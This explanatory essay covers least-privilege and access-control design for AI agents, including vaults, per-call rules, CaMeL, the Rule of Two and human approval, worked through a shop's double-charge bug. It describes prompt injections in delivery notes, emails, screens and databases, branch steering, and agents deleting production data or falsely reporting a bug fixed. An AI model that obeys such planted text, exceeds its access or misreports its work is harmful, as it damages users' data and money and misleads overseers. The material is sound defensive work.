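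In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles for secure computers. One principle was least privilege, which they applied to users as well as programs.

Two of their other principles also matter for agents. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", in the words of the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*. Separation of privilege means that a dangerous action should need two parties to agree, as in the slides' example of launching a missile.

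In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents, partly because nobody knows in advance what access they will need. A payroll program reads the same tables every month, but an agent investigating double charges might need the checkout code, the schedule of overnight jobs or the payment records, depending on what it finds. A draft paper from NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

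Agents can also be persuaded to misuse their access. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each in two kinds of agent. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agent chose each step as it went, and 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they followed complex instructions better. Anthropic and OpenAI reported far lower rates for their newest models in September, so these results are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a current agent. Still, an agent's permissions have to allow for manipulation as well as bugs, unlike those of a payroll program, which can't be persuaded to do anything.

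### What OWASP and NIST recommend

The OWASP list that Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced extends least privilege to a principle of "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains this as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Requiring an agent to ask before each refund, for example, reduces its agency but not its privilege, because it still has a key that can issue refunds.

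NIST has got as far as describing bad practice. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on public comments on the draft paper, warns against several habits:

- People share their own passwords with agents, so nobody can tell afterward who did what.
- Developers give agents keys that never expire and work for anyone who holds them.
- Agents get broad access because narrow access takes longer to set up.
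- Agents run on a developer's computer under the developer's own account.
- Organizations rely on a person to approve each step.

In their place, NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to the person or system it works for, and short-lived credentials that cover one narrow purpose. It argues that existing standards already make much of this possible, including OAuth, which lets a person grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

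A full practice guide is still some way off. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By November 2026, NIST had published a summary of them and was still collecting comments, according to the NCCoE project page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). For now, developers have to choose among designs that researchers and companies have tried.

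### Isolated copies with invented data

The simplest way to protect production is to give the agent an isolated copy of the system, because it can't delete a database it can't reach. The developer writes a script that builds the copy, fills it with invented customers and orders, and connects it to a simulated payment service.

The copy is disposable only if it holds nothing valuable. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which one container, an isolated space for running programs, held the agent's sandbox, its harness and the record of its session. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also had trouble investigating failures because they had to open the container, which often held users' data. Anthropic moved the harness and the record elsewhere, so the system could replace a broken container from a standard recipe.

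Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did when a configuration mistake left Anthropic's security tests connected to the internet. A developer can check for this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the copy before the agent starts.

This design barely limits an agent looking for faults in the app itself, because the agent keeps its browser, its logs and its freedom to experiment. The main drawback is that the copy, like simulated traffic, reproduces only what somebody thought to include. If a simulated payment service discarded idempotency keys after 24 simulated hours, the agent could reproduce the shop's overnight retry in seconds, but anyone who thought to add that rule would already be close to finding the bug.

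### Keys the model never holds

When evidence exists only in production, the agent's tools need a credential to reach it, but the model doesn't need to see the credential. In Anthropic's early design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by persuading Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic considered narrowing what each credential could do, but decided this wasn't enough because it assumed limits on what Claude could do with a restricted credential, and Claude kept getting more capable.

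Anthropic put the keys out of reach instead. For outside services, they stay in a vault, and a request takes this route:

1. Claude requests a tool call, such as looking up a record.
2. The call goes to a proxy, a program that passes requests along, with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the token to fetch the right credential from the vault.
4. The proxy calls the outside service and returns the result.

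Neither Claude nor its harness ever holds the credential. For code repositories, the system sets up the connection before Claude starts work, so Claude can download and upload code without handling the credential.

This would have stopped the first half of the PocketOS accident, in which the agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. It would not stop a confused deputy, because if a malicious delivery note led the agent to request a refund, the proxy would still supply the key that permits it. A developer therefore needs both a vault to prevent theft of the key and narrow permissions to limit its misuse.

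Short token lifetimes also help mainly against theft. A stolen token that expires in 15 minutes is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts a year, but an agent can do damage well within 15 minutes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. NIST also mentions tokens that work only for the program that received them, which makes a stolen copy useless. Anthropic gives no figures on how many attacks its design prevents or how it affects the number of tasks Claude completes.

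### Why is read-only access not safe?

A read-only key rules out the worst accidents, because the service rejects any request to delete or change data. But it doesn't control what happens to the information afterward, so an agent could still release what it reads. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary used the term "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program could not release it.

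The permission applies to one service, but anything the agent reads there, including passwords or planted instructions, stays in its context when it uses all its other tools.

The label can also be wrong. A program can confirm an order or cancel a subscription just by opening a link. A large search of a live database can slow it down for customers, even though it changes no records.

Read-only access also does nothing about planted explanations, which can lead an agent to declare a bug fixed without making a single forbidden request.

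### Rules on every tool call

A credential's permissions are usually the same for every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that sets permissions for each task and changes them as the agent works. The system checks every tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the rules, which would be risky if nothing checked them. So Progent passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that can work out whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they don't, the change takes effect immediately. If they do, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues give this example:

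1. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The model proposes letting the agent read mail and post to Slack. This widens the agent's permissions, so someone has to approve it.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The new rule allows posts to that name only, which narrows the permissions and needs no approval.
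4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model that writes the rules, the solver recognizes the change as a widening, and the approver can refuse it.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as banking and travel booking, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the agent's normal work. In that test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the agent's access, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

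A rule protects only against what its author anticipated. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports that a system called Omega cut the success rate of one class of attacks, in which an agent gains permissions it shouldn't have, from 99.5% to 0%. The tools were simulated, and the researchers had written a policy for each class of attack they tested, so the result shows that enforcement works when the right rule exists.

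Many agents have no such rules. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three frameworks for building agents. All three restricted which tools an agent could use, but by default none checked the inputs to each call. An agent allowed to look up one charge could therefore look up all of them. The paper also cites a study of developers' instruction files for agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. PocketOS's rule against destructive steps seems to have been of this kind, since nothing outside the model enforced it.

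Progent has gaps that matter when agents check their own work. It was built for agents that handle text, so it can't yet limit where an agent clicks on a screen. When a user adds it from outside the agent, it can't monitor the agent's built-in tools. It also doesn't address attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as one that makes it falsely report that a bug is fixed.

### Separating instructions from data

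Progent lets the agent read hostile text and then limits what the agent can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the text away from the part of the agent that makes decisions. It builds on a 2023 idea of Willison's and uses two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) both describe how the system works and extend it.

A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires making sense of untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.

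Suppose the shop's owner asks for a list of customers who used their delivery notes to complain about double charges. The planning model writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model mark each one as a complaint or not, and sends the list to the owner. A note containing "refund my order" can't add a refund to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the note. At most, the text could cause the second model to mark that note wrongly.

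A wrong value can still do damage, for example if it becomes the address that receives the list. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks those labels before every tool call. It can block a call that would send private data to an address that came from a customer's note.

The planning model has to write the program before seeing anything, which is a problem, especially for an agent that works through a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

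Foerster and colleagues' plans contain many small checks. Before each action, a model looks at the screen and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the login page is open, and the program follows a different branch depending on the answer. An attacker who can alter part of the screen can change the answer, which the researchers call branch steering. This lets the attacker choose among the steps already in the plan, but not add new ones. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, and the agent clicked the notice and went to the attacker's site.

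An attacker could use the same weakness to make a check pass when it should fail. If the plan is "check whether the charge appears once, then report", CaMeL guarantees that the agent will follow those steps, but not that what it sees is true.

### What these defenses cost in completed tasks

Most of AgentDojo's tasks suit a defense that plans ahead. Only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require this, and some of the instructions the agent finds in them are legitimate, such as a request to log in before paying. It tests every defense against the same standard attack.

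| Defense | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The task figures come from runs without an attack. DRIFT, like Progent, sets limits from the user's request, but it has another model judge whether a departure from the plan is acceptable. Li also led the work on DRIFT, so its better results deserve some caution.

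CaMeL failed because it could not write a complete program in advance. Its perfect security score means little here, since an agent that did nothing would get the same score. Progent struggled to choose the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful.

These are old models, and better planners may lose less. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found smaller drops in completion rate on AgentDojo's easier tasks, where Progent lowered the rate by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it lowered the completion rate the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues used an attacker that revised its text after seeing which attempts succeeded. Against PIGuard, a filter that tries to recognize injections, this raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 0% to 28%. Against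 Progent, the success rate reached 7.7%. Systems that restrict actions held up better because they don't have to recognize an attack to stop it.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are easier to attack. With no defense, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. When the user specified the action and all its details, the rate was 43.3%.

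So these defenses interfere less with a precise request, which also gives an attacker fewer opportunities. An agent following a strict plan would probably fail at an open-ended request like "Find out why customers are paying twice," but "Count the orders that have two charges" can be fully specified in advance. Agents do both kinds of work, and a developer can give them different permissions for each.

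### The Rule of Two

Meta published a simpler guideline in October 2025, which it called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta recommends supervising the agent, either by having a person approve its actions or by validating them in some other reliable way.

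The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it is stricter for coding agents because it covers changes as well as leaks. Suppose the shop's agent reads raw production orders, including delivery notes, and then edits the payment code. Even with no internet access, it has all three properties if its edits can reach the live shop without review. The owner could have one session read the orders and return only order numbers and times, then have a fresh session, which never sees the notes, edit the code.

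The Rule of Two is a design guideline, so it has no attack success rate. It also treats each property as either present or absent, although a key to every customer's payments is much riskier than a key to one test account. Finally, it is about attackers, but the agent that emptied the hobbyist's database in July did so without any hostile input.

### A verifier that can look but not change

Splitting the work this way also applies separation of privilege to checking. One agent can edit the code but can't see production, and a second has only read access to production. A mistake or prompt injection in either agent has fewer ways to do harm.

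Rajasekaran's evaluator and Dastidar's comparison model were separate from the agents that did the work, but they were meant to catch more errors, and neither experiment measured security. Rajasekaran's evaluator could also change the app's state by clicking through it. This was harmless in a newly built app, but on a live shop, a verifier that presses "Pay" could place a real order.

A verifier can also pass an attack on to other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a prompt injection stored in a database. One agent queries the database and reports to a coordinating agent, so the attacker's text reaches both. If the shop's verifier writes a free-form report on the orders it read, a planted instruction could reach the agent that edits the code. The owner can largely prevent this by restricting the verifier's answer to a fixed form, such as "pass" or "fail" plus a list of order numbers.

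The fixed form leaves out some evidence. Yao and colleagues' agents could usually fix a bug once they had a full description of it, and "fail, order 4417" is much less than that. The owner can reduce the loss by adding more fixed fields, such as the time between charges, but the form will still have no field for a problem the owner didn't expect.

### Human approval

People have been part of access control from the start. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which allows for human judgment. For agents, the prescript is usually a dialog box where the user allows or denies an action.

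If an agent asks for permission too often, its user learns to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to a known attack on logins, in which a thief who has the victim's password sends repeated confirmation requests until the victim approves one. NIST gives no figure for how often users approve agents' requests this way.

People can also read a request and still approve it for the wrong reason. UT Austin's slides distinguish between approving a plan and approving the result. People may skim a plan and approve it because it is confidently worded, or accept the result because they liked the plan. The slides recommend deciding what evidence will count before the agent makes any changes.

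Even a careful reviewer will miss some harmful requests. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten and an attacker can cause ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent. Progent's 0% with human review came from an experiment in which the reviewer's job was to look for inappropriate rules, and an employee in a hurry to finish a task will probably do worse.

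Asking the user for approval less often helps. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of rule changes widened the agent's permissions, so if only those needed approval, a session with 50 changes would interrupt the user about three times. NIST also points to "flight plans", which let a person approve a set of actions in advance.

The harness must then ensure that each approval permits only one action. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that when an agent retries, restarts after a crash or hands work to another agent, it can carry out a single approved action several times. With a refund, the shop could pay the customer more than once. The harness can prevent this by counting how often each approval has been used and keeping the count where the agent can't change it.

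### The checkout bug at four levels of access

The shop's owner can combine these designs, and the best combination depends on how much the agent can see.

| Access | Errors that become visible | What an attacker or a mistake could do | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and tests | Every retry creates a new key | Use a live key left in the project folder | A sandbox without live keys |
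| Isolated copy with browser and logs | Pressing "Pay" twice sends two requests | Charge real cards, if the copy holds a live key | Invented data and a simulated payment service |
| Read-only production telemetry | An overnight job retries after 26 hours | Leak customers' details, or plant a false cause | A fixed query that returns no customer text |
| Production credentials | The log shows a failure, but the customer paid | Issue refunds or new charges | A read-only key in a vault, and rules on each call |

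With **code and tests only**, the agent needs no outside connection. If it needs Stripe's documentation, the owner can save the relevant pages in the project folder so that the agent doesn't end up reading a stranger's integration guide. The saved pages may go out of date, but the agent won't come across anything planted online after they were saved.

The isolated copy should come next, since it exposes the double click at almost no risk. The owner can also have the agent try faults that nobody has reported, such as a lost reply or a payment that arrives a day late. Trying these faults is the easiest way to narrow the gap between the copy and production.

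With **production telemetry**, the owner has to give up either some customer privacy or some diagnostic detail. A fixed query that returns only order numbers, charge times and idempotency keys would reveal the 26-hour gap without showing the agent any customer text. But if the double charges affected only customers with an apostrophe in their names, the agent would see no pattern in the orders. The owner could add a column that records whether each name contains unusual characters, without showing the name itself. Somebody would have to suspect the names first, though, and a person with access to the full records may be better placed to do that than the agent.

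For production credentials, the owner can keep a restricted Stripe key in a vault and let the agent make only one kind of call with it, retrieving a charge for an order on the list. The agent can then find out that a payment logged as failed had gone through, but it can't issue a refund, because neither the key nor the rules permit one. If it needs another kind of record, such as past refunds, it has to ask the owner, who can consider that specific request. Alternatively, the agent could write a program that compares the shop's orders with Stripe's records, and the owner could read it and run it. The agent would then see only the mismatches and need no access to the account.

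Confirming the repair takes less access than finding the bug did. Once the new code is live, the agent needs only a daily count of orders with two charges, which contains no names, customer text or keys. A payment that fails just before the release may not be retried for 26 hours, so the agent can't conclude from a count of zero on the first evening that the overnight job is fixed.
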